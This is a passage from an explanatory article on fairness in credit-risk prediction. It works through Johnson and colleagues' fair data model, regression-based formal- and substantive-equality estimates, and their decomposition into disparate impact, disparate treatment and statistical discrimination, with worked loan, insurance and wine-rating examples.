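The data would refute this version of the model if 60% of group B were poorly educated people who defaulted and 60% of group A were poorly educated people who repaid. In the model, a poorly educated person's chance of defaulting depends on reliability, which is equally common in both groups. If everyone had little education, at least 60% would therefore default and at least 60% would repay, which is impossible. The general rule, called the instrumental inequality, is that for each level of education, the largest share of any group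 who have that education and defaulted, plus the largest share of any group who have it and repaid, cannot exceed 100%. In Johnson and colleagues' loan data, the sums are 82% for little education and 67% for much education, so the data do not refute this version.

If the bank assumes nothing about xᵤ, no records can refute the fairness assumption. To prove this, take any distribution of s, xₒ and Y whatever, and let xᵤ equal Y. Anyone who knows xᵤ then knows whether the borrower defaults, and neither race nor education can add anything:

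P(Y = 1 | s, xₒ, xᵤ) = 1 if xᵤ = 1, and 0 if xᵤ = 0

The right-hand side does not contain s, so the fairness assumption holds, and the distribution of the recorded variables has not changed. Every possible set of records therefore fits some fair model. The same proof works with suspect variables, since w drops out in the same way.

This is a case of a more general theorem. Any set of variables that has a joint distribution has a hidden common cause that makes them independent of one another once its value is known. Suppes (1988), in *Probabilistic Causality in Space and Time*, credits the theorem to work published with Zanotti in 1981. *Causality and Symmetry* adds that the hidden cause can be deterministic, meaning that it fixes the value of every variable.

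Restrictions on the hidden cause can make such a theory testable. *Causality and Symmetry* considers two variables whose roles can be swapped without changing any probabilities. If the hidden cause must also give both variables the same expected value, such a cause exists only when their correlation is not negative. *When Are Probabilistic Explanations Possible* (1981) cites the best-known example, Bell's inequality in physics. The inequality follows from requiring a hidden variable to make certain measurements of particle spin conditionally independent, and quantum mechanics violates it.

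Johnson and colleagues allow xᵤ to include income during the term of the loan, and a month-by-month record of a borrower's income and expenses nearly determines whether they default. Letting xᵤ equal Y is therefore close to what they allow, even though nobody would call a default a legitimate predictor of itself. Requiring xᵤ to consist of facts that exist when the applicant applies would rule out xᵤ = Y, but the assumption would still be untestable, because the formula above fits steady income at the time of application to any two default rates strictly between 0% and 100%.

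Evidence can still make a particular explanation more or less plausible. The bank could ask a sample of borrowers about their income and check whether accounting for it removes the gap between equally educated groups. If it doesn't, a defender of the fairness assumption could propose another variable, but that variable would have to differ enough between the groups to explain the gap. A hidden yes-or-no characteristic can explain a ten-point gap only if it is at least ten points more common in one group. If having it changes the risk of default by only 20 points, it must be 50 points more common, and few characteristics differ that much between equally educated groups.

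### "Are not" or "ought not"

The fairness assumption has the same two readings as the definition of a sensitive variable. The factual reading is that sensitive variables *are not* relevant once all the legitimate information is known. This is true in the fair version of the steady-income example and false in the unrestricted version. The moral reading is that they *ought not* to be relevant. On this reading, a bank could believe the unrestricted version and still have a duty to make its estimates as if the link from s to Y did not exist.

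If the factual claim is true, a bank with full information loses no accuracy by ignoring race, but if the claim is false, fairness makes the estimates worse. Suppose the unrestricted version is true and the bank has recorded income. An estimate of 20% for everyone with little education and a steady income is then five points too low for group B and five points too high for group A. Someone who accepts only the moral reading has to argue that fairness justifies such errors.

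For some predictions, only the moral reading is plausible. Women live longer than men on average, partly for biological reasons, so an annuity company could hardly claim that sex is irrelevant to how long its customers will live. The company or a legislature could still decide that men and women should pay the same.

In lending, the factual reading is easier to defend, partly because xᵤ can contain so much. Suppose a racist manager fires a borrower, who then defaults. If losing a job counts as legitimate information, race has no direct bearing on the default and the fairness assumption holds. The assumption fails if job loss is excluded because discrimination caused it. Race affects repayment through things that happen to people, so if xᵤ includes enough of them, race has no direct link to default. The factual claim then becomes true almost automatically, and the main dispute is over which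 of those things are legitimate. People had to settle the same question in the last section for variables they could see, but here they have to settle it for variables that nobody has recorded.

### Arrows that do not stand for causes

Johnson and colleagues mean their graphs to represent only conditional independence, but they sometimes use causal language. When they explain their example graph of university admissions, they say that an arrow's direction captures a causal relationship, and they describe the fair model as one where s has no "direct effect" on Y. A reader could easily conclude that the fair model is a theory of what causes default.

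Dawid calls this slide reification and warns against it. In a graph that represents only conditional independence, an arrow has no meaning of its own. Dawid compares it to a construction line in an architect's plan, which helps the architect draw the house but represents no part of it. For example, the graphs A → B → C, A ← B ← C and A ← B → C all imply the same thing, that A and C are independent given B.

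We can draw the fair data model, for example, with arrows from s to xₒ and xᵤ, from xₒ to xᵤ, and from both xₒ and xᵤ to Y. If we reverse every arrow, default appears to cause income and education, which in turn appear to cause race. This is absurd as a causal theory, but the reversed graph has the same links and implies the same single independence, so on the narrow reading it is the same model. The fairness assumption is also symmetrical, because it is equivalent to saying that once we have all the legitimate information about a borrower, learning whether they defaulted tells us nothing more about their race.

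Under the narrow reading, the analyst does not have to explain what it would mean to intervene on a sensitive characteristic. Dawid defines a causal effect by intervention, so A affects B if setting A to different values from outside changes the distribution of B. It is hard to say what setting a person's race would mean, and Johnson and colleagues regard treating sensitive characteristics as causes as "fraught with difficulties."

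But causes matter before anyone draws the graph, because whether education or steady income is legitimate depends on why the groups differ in it. In the fair version, group B has fewer people with a steady income. If employers have been turning group B's members away, income is suspect under the test for prejudicial association, and the bank should not have put it in xᵤ. The conditional independencies would be the same either way. Dawid (2010) argues in *Beware of the DAG!* that formal causal language should be kept separate from intuitive causal assumptions. Johnson and colleagues' graphs are formal but contain no causal language, so the causal assumptions about employers and schools have to be stated and defended elsewhere.

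### Why a precise definition needs full data

The fairness assumption mentions xᵤ, which is why the 2022 revision by Johnson and colleagues holds that only full data allow a precise definition of fairness. A bank with partial records can check a similar equation without it,

P(Y | s, xₒ) = P(Y | xₒ)

but neither equation implies the other.

The partial equation can fail even when the fairness assumption is true. In the fair version of the example, equally educated borrowers in different groups default at different rates, although group membership has no bearing on default once income is known. Johnson and colleagues report that Kamishima and colleagues define "direct prejudice" as dependence between the outcome and the sensitive variable given the legitimate variables. These data would show direct prejudice under that definition if it were applied only to the recorded variables.

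The partial equation can also hold when the fairness assumption is false. Suppose that 40% of group B have a steady income, and that 15% of them default, compared with 65% of the rest of the group. In group A, 60% have a steady income, and 25% of them default, compared with 75% of the rest. The overall default rate in the records is then 45% for both groups. Group A's default rate is ten points higher at each level of income, but its larger share of steady earners offsets the difference.

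No bank has full data, and some of what belongs in xᵤ has not happened yet. It is also unclear which variables full data should include, because the fairness assumption would hold for every data set if the variables determined the outcome. The definition is precise only if someone specifies which unrecorded facts count as legitimate. For banks with partial records, the 2022 revision uses regression to estimate the full-data models conservatively.

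## How can a prediction follow the fair data model when the data do not?

In the fair data model, group membership has no direct link to default. A bank's records often show such a link, because equally educated borrowers from different groups default at different rates. Johnson and colleagues leave the records unchanged, fit a regression to all the data, split its predictions into parts, and keep only the parts that the fair model allows.

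Their example is the set of 1,000 invented loans that supplied the default rates in the last section.

| | Low education, group B | Low education, group A | High education, group B | High education, group A | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowers | 450 | 150 | 100 | 300 | 1,000 |
| Defaults | 225 | 60 | 20 | 30 | 335 |
| Default rate | 50% | 40% | 20% | 10% | 33.5% |

Let x be 1 for high education and 0 for low, and let s be 1 for group A and 0 for group B. Linear regression looks for the coefficients that make the sum of the squared errors as small as possible. For these records it gives

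estimated risk = 0.50 − 0.30x − 0.10s

The formula reproduces all four default rates exactly, because high education lowers the rate by 30 points in both groups and group A's rate is 10 points lower at both levels of education. Real data rarely fit a formula this well, but Johnson and colleagues chose these numbers so that a simple regression would give accurate probabilities and readers could judge the estimates person by person.

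This prediction, the full model, is the most accurate of the five compared, and it explicitly charges group B more than group A for the same education.

### Taking out the direct contribution of group

If education is legitimate, the fair data model lacks only the link between s and default. The matching step in the regression is to stop the term −0.10s from distinguishing between applicants. The bank fits the regression with s included and then predicts with s held at its average, s̄, for everyone:

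formal-equality estimate = β₀ + βₓx + βₛs̄

Here β₀, βₓ and βₛ are the coefficients from the full model. Group A makes up 45% of the borrowers, so the last term is −0.10 × 0.45 = −0.045. The estimate is 45.5% for anyone with low education and 15.5% for anyone with high education.

Any fixed value of s would treat the two groups alike, but using the average also makes the predicted total number of defaults correct. If the bank entered s = 0 for everyone, it would expect 380 defaults among the 1,000 borrowers, and with s = 1 it would expect 280. With the average, s = 0.45, it expects 335, the number that occurred. Johnson and colleagues omit the s term from their estimate, which is equivalent because they first centre the variables by subtracting their averages.

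Economists had already worked out the two steps. Pope and Sydnor (2011) proposed them in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models* for models that set prices or decide eligibility. *Equal Protection Under Algorithms* (2020) adopts the method for risk scores in criminal courts and calls it "colorblinding" the inputs. According to Johnson and colleagues, an older literature on salary discrimination also used these estimates, but only as a preliminary step and without arguing that they were fair. Johnson and colleagues supply that argument by deriving the estimates from the fairness assumption.

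A more complicated model may have no single coefficient for s that the bank could neutralise. Insurance researchers have a version that works for any model. As *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* explains, it needs a prediction for every combination of x and s, and a set of weights P*(s) that does not depend on x:

discrimination-free price = Σₛ E[Y | x, s] · P*(s)

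Zhang and colleagues credit the formula to Lindholm and colleagues. If the weights are the groups' shares of all borrowers, a poorly educated applicant's estimate is 0.55 × 50% + 0.45 × 40% = 45.5%, the same as before.

The race-blind prediction from the first section is also an average of group-specific predictions, but its weights are P(s | x), each group's share of the people with the applicant's education. Three quarters of the poorly educated borrowers belong to group B, so the race-blind estimate for them is 0.75 × 50% + 0.25 × 40% = 47.5%. An applicant's education therefore changes both the group-specific predictions, as it should, and the weights.

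### Why deleting group first gives a different answer

Suppose the bank deletes s before fitting. Of the 600 borrowers with low education, 285 defaulted, or 47.5%. Of the 400 with high education, 50 defaulted, or 12.5%. The coefficient on education is now −0.35 instead of −0.30.

To see where the extra five points come from, write the full model as

Y = β₀ + βₓx + βₛs + e

where e is the error. Next, run a second regression that predicts group from education:

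s = λ₀ + λx + v

where v is the part of s that education cannot predict. Replacing s in the full model with this expression gives

Y = (β₀ + βₛλ₀) + (βₓ + βₛλ)x + (βₛv + e)

Neither v nor e is correlated with x, so regressing Y on x alone gives the coefficient βₓ + βₛλ. Statisticians call the extra term, βₛλ, omitted-variable bias. Johnson and colleagues call βₓ the direct effect and βₛλ the indirect effect.

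Group A makes up 25% of the borrowers with low education and 75% of those with high education, so λ is 0.5. The indirect effect is −0.10 × 0.5 = −0.05, which accounts for the extra five points. Without s in the model, the estimated effect of education includes part of the effect of group.

In the town with two neighbourhoods, address predicted default only because it was correlated with group. It had no effect within either group, so βₓ was zero. Group B's share was 70 percentage points higher in South than in North, and group B's default rate was ten points higher than group A's. Multiplying 0.7 by ten points gives seven points, the whole difference between the race-blind estimates of 11% in North and 18% in South. The formal-equality estimate would have been 14.5% in both neighbourhoods, so it removes redlining completely in that example.

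*Equal Protection Under Algorithms* applies the same formula to the risk that 100 imaginary defendants, 50 Black and 50 white, will miss a court date. Forty of the Black defendants and 15 of the white ones have a criminal record. If the regression includes race, having a record raises the predicted risk by 54.1 points. If the regression excludes race, a record raises it by 70.7 points, so 16.6 points of the apparent effect of a record are due to race. The gap in average predicted risk between Black and white defendants is 60 points if the analyst uses race both to fit the model and to predict, 35 if the analyst deletes race before fitting, and 27 if the analyst fits with race but then predicts with every defendant's race set to the average.

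The formula is an arithmetical relation between two regressions on the same data, so it holds whether or not the coefficients measure causes. It would hold even if having a criminal record did not cause people to miss court.

The indirect effect disappears if βₛ or λ is zero. If λ is zero, education does not help predict group, so it cannot act as a proxy for it. If βₛ is zero, group has no effect for education to absorb. This is the linear version of the first section's condition for deleting group safely.

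The formal-equality estimate can discard accurate information, such as the extra five points in the loan example. In the fair version of these records from the last section, steady income explains the whole gap between equally educated borrowers. In that version, well-educated borrowers have steady incomes more often partly because more of them belong to group A. A bank that deletes group from its records benefits from this fact about a legitimate variable, while the formal-equality estimate discards it. In the unrestricted version, the same five points can reflect group membership itself, and the fairness assumption requires the bank to discard them. The bank can't tell from its records which version is true, so the formal-equality estimate is the cautious choice. It also loses very little accuracy here, as the comparison of errors below shows.

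### Using the shift to audit insurers

Regulators have used the difference between the two coefficients as a test. Under a 2023 draft regulation in Colorado, an insurer would fit one regression with race and one without, and compare the coefficients on its non-traditional variables. If a variable's coefficient changes, that variable may contribute to unfair discrimination. Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, point out that this is a test for omitted-variable bias, although the draft does not say so. The Federal Trade Commission used the same logic in 2007 to study whether credit-based insurance scores were a proxy for race.

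Huang and Hooker also found that the usual test of whether a shift is statistically significant is wrong because it treats the two regressions as independent. Both use the same prices, so their errors largely move together. In their data on 34 car insurers in Illinois, the usual test overstated the uncertainty of the shift about twelvefold and flagged none of the insurers. With the correct formula, the shift was significant for all 34, and for 16 of them it also exceeded the threshold that Huang and Hooker had set. They present this as an illustration rather than a verdict on any company, because the data describe zip codes instead of customers and only approximate race.

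A shift is also weaker evidence against a variable than the Colorado draft might suggest. Huang and Hooker tested the coefficient of a measure of risk, which is about as legitimate as an insurance variable can be. In the loan example, education's coefficient shrinks by a seventh when the bank adds group, whether education is legitimate or suspect. The shift shows that the coefficient included some of the effect of group. The bank can correct this by using the coefficient from the full model, without giving up the variable.

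### The parts of a prediction

Johnson and colleagues go further and split the full model's prediction for each person into parts. They divide group membership into a portion that education can predict and a portion that it cannot. They also divide education into the average for the person's group and the person's distance from that average. Multiplying each portion by its coefficient from the full model gives four parts:

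- Disparate impact (di) is the contribution of group membership as far as education predicts it.
- Disparate treatment (dt) is the contribution of the rest of group membership.
- Statistical discrimination (sd) is the contribution of the group's average education.
- The unique part (u) is the contribution of the person's distance from that average.

For a poorly educated member of group B, education predicts a 25% chance of being in group A, which is 20 points below the overall share of 45%. Multiplying this difference by −0.10 adds 2 points to the estimated risk, which is the disparate impact. Because the person is not in group A, the remaining portion of s is −0.25, which adds 2.5 points of disparate treatment. In group B, 18.2% of borrowers have high education, compared with 40% overall, and multiplying that difference by −0.30 adds 6.5 points. The person's own education is below group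 B's average, which adds another 5.5 points. Adding these amounts to the overall default rate of 33.5% gives an estimated risk of 50%.

The same steps for the other borrowers give these figures, in percentage points:

| Part | Low education, group B | Low education, group A | High education, group B | High education, group A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall default rate | 33.5 | 33.5 | 33.5 | 33.5 |
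| Disparate impact (di) | +2.0 | +2.0 | −3.0 | −3.0 |
| Disparate treatment (dt) | +2.5 | −7.5 | +7.5 | −2.5 |
| Statistical discrimination (sd) | +6.5 | −8.0 | +6.5 | −8.0 |
| Unique part (u) | +5.5 | +20.0 | −24.5 | −10.0 |
| Full model | 50.0 | 40.0 | 20.0 | 10.0 |

If the bank deletes the group variable before fitting, it removes only dt from its predictions. The prediction for a poorly educated person is then 47.5 in both groups (50.0 − 2.5 in group B and 40.0 + 7.5 in group A). The formal-equality estimate also leaves out di, which lowers both predictions to 45.5.

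Johnson and colleagues name the wrong term when they write that removing the sensitive variable "allows for redlining via the term dt." The term should be di. By construction, dt comes from the part of group membership that is uncorrelated with education, so a model whose only input is education cannot reproduce it. Their later discussion of the loan table correctly gives di as the difference between the estimate that omits group and the formal-equality estimate.

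The legal names also match the law only loosely. Courts apply disparate impact to the whole effect of a neutral policy on a protected group. A bank that uses the formal-equality estimate has removed di, but its average estimate is still 14.5 points higher for group B because fewer members of group B are well educated. A plaintiff could still claim disparate impact, and the bank would have to defend its use of education.

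The sd part is the one whose treatment depends on how people view education. Johnson and colleagues write it as sd+ if the variable is legitimate and sd− if it is suspect, though the arithmetic is identical. They say sd+ has to stay if education is legitimate. Without it, two people with the same education would get different estimates because they belong to different groups, so group membership itself would become an advantage or a handicap. If education is suspect, the group averages may be products of discrimination, and the bank has to remove sd−.

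### The substantive-equality estimate

If education is suspect, w replaces x, and the fair data model also lacks the link between w and default. Johnson and colleagues still keep part of w, because the bank may use a suspect variable as a stand-in for missing legitimate information, but not for race.

Separating those two uses precisely is difficult, so Johnson and colleagues take a conservative approach and remove everything in w that s can predict. What remains is the person's distance from their group's average, w̄ₛ:

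substantive-equality estimate = Ȳ + β_w(w − w̄ₛ)

Ȳ is the overall default rate and β_w is the coefficient on w in the full model. The bank can get the same result by subtracting the group averages from w and then treating the adjusted variable as legitimate. The approach is conservative because it may also remove harmless information, such as differences between two groups' neighbourhoods that have benign causes.

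In the loan records, 18.2% of group B and 66.7% of group A have high education. The four estimates are:

- Low education, group B: 33.5% − 30% × (0 − 0.182) = 39.0%
- Low education, group A: 33.5% − 30% × (0 − 0.667) = 53.5%
- High education, group B: 33.5% − 30% × (1 − 0.182) = 9.0%
- High education, group A: 33.5% − 30% × (1 − 0.667) = 23.5%

At each level of education, the estimate is now 14.5 points higher for group A, although in the records group A repays better at both levels, by ten points. Johnson and colleagues admit that the estimates look counterintuitive and, without a claim about society, appear to discriminate against group A.

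The claim is that the groups differ in average education entirely because of how society has treated them. On that view, high education is a greater achievement in group B, where everyone faced obstacles and 82% have low education, than in group A, where most people are well educated. Low education is also more surprising in group A. The estimates are higher for people who are further above their own group's average. Universities do something similar when they compare applicants' test scores within a region.

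This account may hold on average without fitting every individual. A member of group A who grew up poor and went to a bad school gets the same estimate as one who had every advantage. Johnson and colleagues concede that if some members of group A had no benefit, or some members of group B had no disadvantage, the estimates only approximate a fair correction. Race or sex is a crude substitute for the ideal sensitive variable, which would record exactly what opportunities each person had.

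Another problem with calling these numbers estimates of risk is that they do not match the actual defaults. They imply about 70 defaults among the 300 well-educated members of group A, where only 30 occurred, and about 175 among the 450 poorly educated members of group B, where 225 occurred. An injustice in schooling may be a good reason to lend to group B on better terms, but it does not make group A more likely to default. The substantive-equality estimate is therefore easier to defend as a basis for deciding how to treat people than as a forecast of whether they will default.

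The choice between treating education as legitimate or suspect matters in this model only because the groups' average education differs. If the averages were equal, subtracting them would change everyone's education by the same amount, so the formal and substantive estimates would be identical. *Decomposing Direct and Indirect Biases in Linear Models under Demographic Parity Constraint* (Tierny, Charpentier and Hu, 2025) describes earlier work in which Chzhen and Schreuder make the stronger assumption that all the other variables are independent of group. Averaging the groups' intercepts is then enough to give every group the same distribution of predictions.

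Equal averages don't guarantee equal distributions. Tierny and colleagues call equal averages weak demographic parity and equal distributions strong demographic parity. The substantive-equality estimates satisfy only the weak form, because group A's predictions are more spread out than group B's. To achieve the strong form in their own model, Tierny and colleagues subtract the group average and then rescale each group's predictions to a common spread. In the loan example, rescaling would change the estimates for group B from 39.0% and 9.0% to 39.5% and 6.5%, and those for group A from 53.5% and 23.5% to 51.5% and 24.5%. The distributions would still differ, because the strong-parity result relies on variables that follow a bell curve, and education here has only two values.

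### Comparing the five predictions

The fifth prediction that Johnson and colleagues compare uses none of the variables and gives everyone the overall default rate. The gap in the table is group B's average estimate minus group A's.

| Prediction | Parts it keeps | Low education, group B | Low education, group A | High education, group B | High education, group A | Gap (points) | Root mean squared error |
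|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | di, dt, sd, u | 50.0% | 40.0% | 20.0% | 10.0% | 24.5 | 0.438 |
| Group excluded | di, sd, u | 47.5% | 47.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 17.0 | 0.440 |
| Formal equality | sd, u | 45.5% | 45.5% | 15.5% | 15.5% | 14.5 | 0.440 |
| Substantive equality | u | 39.0% | 53.5% | 9.0% | 23.5% | 0 | 0.454 |
| No covariates | none | 33.5% | 33.5% | 33.5% | 33.5% | 0 | 0.472 |

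This table differs in two ways from the one Johnson and colleagues printed. They give the overall default rate as .35, but 335 defaults among 1,000 borrowers is .335. They also report values between 13.84 and 14.93 for "RMSE" (root mean squared error), which cannot exceed 1 when every outcome is 0 or 1 and the predictions lie between them.

The full model predicted 0.5 for each of the 450 poorly educated members of group B, half of whom defaulted. Each prediction is therefore off by 0.5, and the squared errors add up to 450 × 0.25 = 112.5. The other three columns add 36, 16 and 27, for a total of 191.5. The square root of 191.5 is 13.84, the printed figure, so Johnson and colleagues took the root of the sum instead of the mean. Dividing 13.84 by the square root of 1,000, about 31.6, gives the correct root mean squared error of 0.438. The mistake affects all five predictions equally and does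 not change their order.

Deleting the group variable reduces the gap from 24.5 points to 17.0, and the formal-equality estimate reduces it to 14.5. Both methods give equally educated people the same estimate, so comparing such people across groups would not reveal which method the bank was using. But deleting group gives education more weight. Compared with the formal-equality estimate, it raises the estimate for people with low education by two points and lowers the estimate for people with high education by three. Group B is harmed most because it makes up three quarters of the borrowers with low education.

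The errors look similar because education and group don't predict individual defaults very well. The differences are clearer when we compare each method with giving everyone the same estimate, which has a total squared error of 222.8. The full model reduces this to 191.5. Deleting group achieves 94% of that reduction, formal equality 92%, and substantive equality only 52%.

Substantive equality still has a smaller error than the prediction without covariates, although both give the groups the same average estimate. Johnson and colleagues infer that a bank required to equalise these averages would prefer substantive equality. They also think it is fairer, because giving everyone the same estimate ignores merit and so does not provide equality of opportunity in either sense.

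These comparisons measure accuracy against the bank's own records. They show how much accuracy a lender gives up by using each method to predict defaults like the ones it has already seen. Someone who thinks discrimination affected who defaulted will give the errors less weight.

### When the bank needs to know an applicant's group

Both estimates require the bank to record group membership for past borrowers. The formal-equality estimate does not require it for new applicants, because once the bank has fitted the model, it enters the average of s for everybody.

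*Equal Protection Under Algorithms* relies on this to argue that the method is lawful in the United States, where courts apply strict scrutiny to most government classifications by race. It argues that the Constitution forbids treating people differently because of race, and that a model which uses race only during fitting does so to prevent such treatment. It adds that courts have not applied strict scrutiny to every official use of race, and have upheld, for example, census questions about race and police descriptions of suspects that mention it. Prince and Schwarcz are less comfortable with the same procedure, which they describe as explicitly discriminating by group to stop people from feeling the effects of discrimination.

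A second method in the same work fits the model to white defendants only, then applies it to everyone. Its predictions differ from the first method's when a variable predicts differently in different groups. Among the white defendants in the example, a criminal record raises the predicted risk by 66.6 points instead of 54.1. The method uses white defendants because biased policing may have distorted Black defendants' records, making it harder to learn from them what a record predicts. But it still uses each Black defendant's own record to predict that person's risk. If police arrested that person unfairly, the estimate will be too high even if the model's coefficients are accurate. In the example, the gap between the groups' average predicted risks is 33 points, compared with 27 for the first method.

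The legal argument for using race only during fitting does not cover the substantive-equality estimate, because the bank must know each new applicant's group to subtract the right average. Two applicants who differ only in group get different estimates. In the loan example, a poorly educated applicant's estimated risk is 39.0% in one group and 53.5% in the other. A court that regards any difference in treatment by race as suspect would object to this estimate more readily than to the race-blind model, even though the race-blind model leaves a 17-point gap between the groups and the substantive-equality estimate leaves none.

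## How are mixed variables and black-box predictions handled, and how well does it work?

Both estimates in the last section give every non-sensitive variable the same label, but a bank's records usually contain some legitimate variables and some suspect ones. For a bank that considers education legitimate (x) and address suspect (w), Johnson and colleagues give a procedure with three steps:

1. Regress default on all the variables: Y = β₀ + βₛs + βₓx + β_w w + e.
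2. Regress address on group and education: w = λ₀ + λₛs + λₓx + v. Dropping the group term gives the formal-equality estimate of address, ŵ = λ₀ + λₓx.
3. Predict default with the coefficients from step 1, but drop the group term and replace w with ŵ + v.

Since ŵ + v equals w − λₛs, the result is

total-model estimate = β₀ + βₓx + β_w(w − λₛs)

where s is measured from its average, which keeps the overall default rate correct. The bank uses education as recorded. From address it subtracts the difference that group membership makes among people with the same education.

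### Adjusting address for group alone

Johnson and colleagues also give what they describe as a more direct way to construct the same estimates. The bank regresses address on group alone, subtracts what group predicts, and treats the remainder as a legitimate variable. The formula is the same except that γ, the coefficient from that regression, replaces λₛ.

The omitted-variable formula from the last section gives γ = λₛ + λₓδ, where δ is the difference in average education between the groups, so the two versions' predictions differ by β_w λₓδs. They agree for everyone only if the groups have the same average education, education does not predict address within a group, or address does not help predict default.

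Suppose groups A and B are the same size, and 70% of group A and 30% of group B have high education. In group A, 40% of people with low education and 90% of people with high education live in North, the richer neighbourhood. In group B, 20% of people with low education and 70% of people with high education live there. Let the full regression be 0.45 − 0.20x − 0.10w − 0.05s, with w = 1 for North and s = 1 for group A. The table gives the estimated risk for a resident of North with high education, and how much group B's average estimate exceeds group A's.

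| Treatment of the variables | Group B | Group A | Average gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 15.0% | 10.0% | 17 |
| Education and address legitimate | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12 |
| Address suspect, adjusted for group and education | 11.5% | 13.5% | 10 |
| Address suspect, adjusted for group alone | 10.5% | 14.5% | 8 |
| Education and address suspect | 6.5% | 18.5% | 0 |

In group A, 75% of people live in North, compared with 35% in group B. Of that 40-point difference, 20 points remain among equally educated people, and the other 20 arise because group A is better educated and educated people tend to live in North. The three-step procedure removes only the 20 points that education does not explain. The shortcut removes all 40, leaving no average difference in address between the groups.

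The three-step procedure fits the labels better than the shortcut does. If education is legitimate, a group's high average education should not count against its members. Under the shortcut, a well-educated resident of North has an estimate four points higher in group A than in group B, and two of those points arise only because group A is better educated on average. The shortcut also fails Johnson and colleagues' own definition of an impartial estimate, which requires the part of the estimate that x cannot predict to be uncorrelated with s. A regulator might still prefer the shortcut if it wanted address to reveal nothing about group, even through education.

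### Correcting a score from an unknown model

Lenders often rely on scores whose formulas are trade secrets. Such a score may carry discrimination, so Johnson and colleagues treat it as a suspect variable. The bank adds the score, Y†, to its regression:

Y = β₀ + βₛs + βₓx + β_w w + β†Y† + e

It then adjusts the score for group, as it did address. It needs the scores and outcomes of past borrowers, but does not need to know how the vendor computed the scores, or even whether the vendor used race.

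Suppose that a vendor's score is accurate except that it adds ten points to the risk of everyone in group B. A regression of the score on group and education will detect the ten points, and the bank can subtract them. If the vendor adds the ten points only for members of group B who rent their homes, the correction subtracts the average increase from everyone in group B, so renters' scores are still too high and homeowners' scores are now too low. The correction removes the score's linear association with group, but a score can also discriminate in other ways.

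The bank must also know each new applicant's group to make the subtraction. The correction therefore faces the same legal objection as the substantive-equality estimate, even when it is meant to undo a vendor's use of race.

### The wine experiment

Johnson and colleagues tested their methods on about 6,500 ratings of wine quality, on a scale from 0 to 10. The sensitive variable was colour, and about a quarter of the wines were red. Ten other variables, such as acidity, sugar and pH, described each wine. To imitate discrimination, the researchers raised the ratings of a random 70% of the white wines by one point. This increased the average advantage of white wines from 0.24 points to 0.94. They fitted each model to the biased ratings and tested it on other wines, using both the biased and the original ratings.

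They compared ordinary least squares regression with a random forest, which averages many decision trees and served as the black box. They let the forest use the wine's colour. The formal-equality correction of the forest treated its output as suspect and the other variables as legitimate, while the substantive-equality correction treated them all as suspect. They also tested a 2013 method by Calders and colleagues, which sorts the wines into five bins by estimated probability of being white and removes the average difference between colours within each bin.

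| Method | Error on biased ratings | Error on raw ratings | White minus red, average prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Least squares, formal equality | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.60 |
| Least squares, substantive equality | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.00 |
| Random forest | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Random forest, formal equality | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| Random forest, substantive equality | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.00 |
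| Calders and colleagues | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.79 |

The errors are root mean squared errors, in rating points. Every correction made the predictions less accurate on the biased ratings and more accurate on the raw ones, as expected if the corrections remove some of the added bias. The forest stayed more accurate than the regression after the same correction, so a bank could in principle keep a complicated model and correct its output.

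Much of the forest's lead in accuracy over the method of Calders and colleagues comes from its being a more flexible model. The forest had a lower error than the older method even before correction. On the raw ratings, the corrected regressions had errors of 0.92 and 0.91, against 0.92 for the older method. However, the older method leaves most of the gap between colours in place. Johnson and colleagues explain that the other variables often identify a wine's colour almost perfectly, so most bins contain wines of nearly one colour, with few of the other colour for comparison.

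### What randomly added bias can show

The regression handled the bias well because the bias depended only on colour. Across 1,000 biased samples, the coefficient on white wine rose by an average of 0.7, exactly the average bonus, and the other coefficients hardly changed. Johnson and colleagues call this result trivial, given how they added the bias. If they had raised the ratings of only sweet white wines, some of the bonus would have gone into the coefficient on sugar, and dropping the colour term would not have removed that part. Discrimination in lending is more likely to resemble the bonus for sweet wines, since a loan officer may treat a rich applicant from group B quite differently from a poor one.

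The corrections also left part of the bias in the predictions. Johnson and colleagues say that their estimates are exactly the same whether they use biased or raw data, but this is true only of the coefficients. About three quarters of the wines were white, so the bonus raised the average rating by about half a point (0.7 × 0.75). The corrected predictions keep the average of the data they came from, so the correction spreads the white wines' bonus over all the wines. This has a large effect on the errors. Giving every wine the average biased rating produces an error of 1.02 on the raw ratings, but without the half-point shift the error would be about 0.87, lower than that of any linear method in the table. If past discrimination had inflated the recorded defaults of group B, the formal-equality estimate would similarly spread the excess over all applicants.

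Another difficulty is that nobody knows whether the raw ratings are fair. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that the ideal test would use impartial data, but choosing such data requires having already solved the problem. In the raw ratings, white wines score 0.24 points higher on average, yet 0.14 points lower than red wines with the same measurements, an example of Simpson's paradox. The formal-equality correction removes both the artificial bonus for white wines and the original advantage of comparable reds, so it leaves a gap of 0.60, well above the raw 0.24. (A raw coefficient of −0.14 implies a gap of 0.38, so the printed −0.14 and 0.60 probably come from different versions of the regression.) The test counts the removal of the reds' advantage as an error, although that advantage may have reflected the tasters' prejudice.

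For the same reason, we cannot use the test to decide whether to treat the measurements as legitimate or suspect. The two corrections differ by 0.01 in raw error, and a different bonus size could have reversed their ranking.

Grabowicz, Takatsu and Lafuerza (2019), in *Supervised learning algorithms resilient to discriminatory data perturbations*, used simulated data so that they would know the fair decisions. They generated sets of 10,000 people with two relevant characteristics and a binary protected one, computed fair decisions from the relevant characteristics alone, and then distorted those decisions. Some distortions depended directly on the protected characteristic, while others changed how much a relevant characteristic counted. They measured a method's resilience by dividing the error of a model trained on the fair decisions by the error of the method trained on the distorted ones,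 with both errors measured against the fair decisions, so a value of 1 is perfect. Their own method, which averages predictions over the protected characteristic, came closer to the fair decisions on average than the earlier methods they tested.

This test is more demanding than the wine experiment, but it favours the method because the fair and the distorted decisions both came from the same family of formulas that the method fits. Some distortions are also impossible to detect from the records. If employers give too much weight to an aptitude test on which one group does badly, their decisions look exactly like fair decisions in a job where the test matters that much.

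### Averaging predictions in non-linear models

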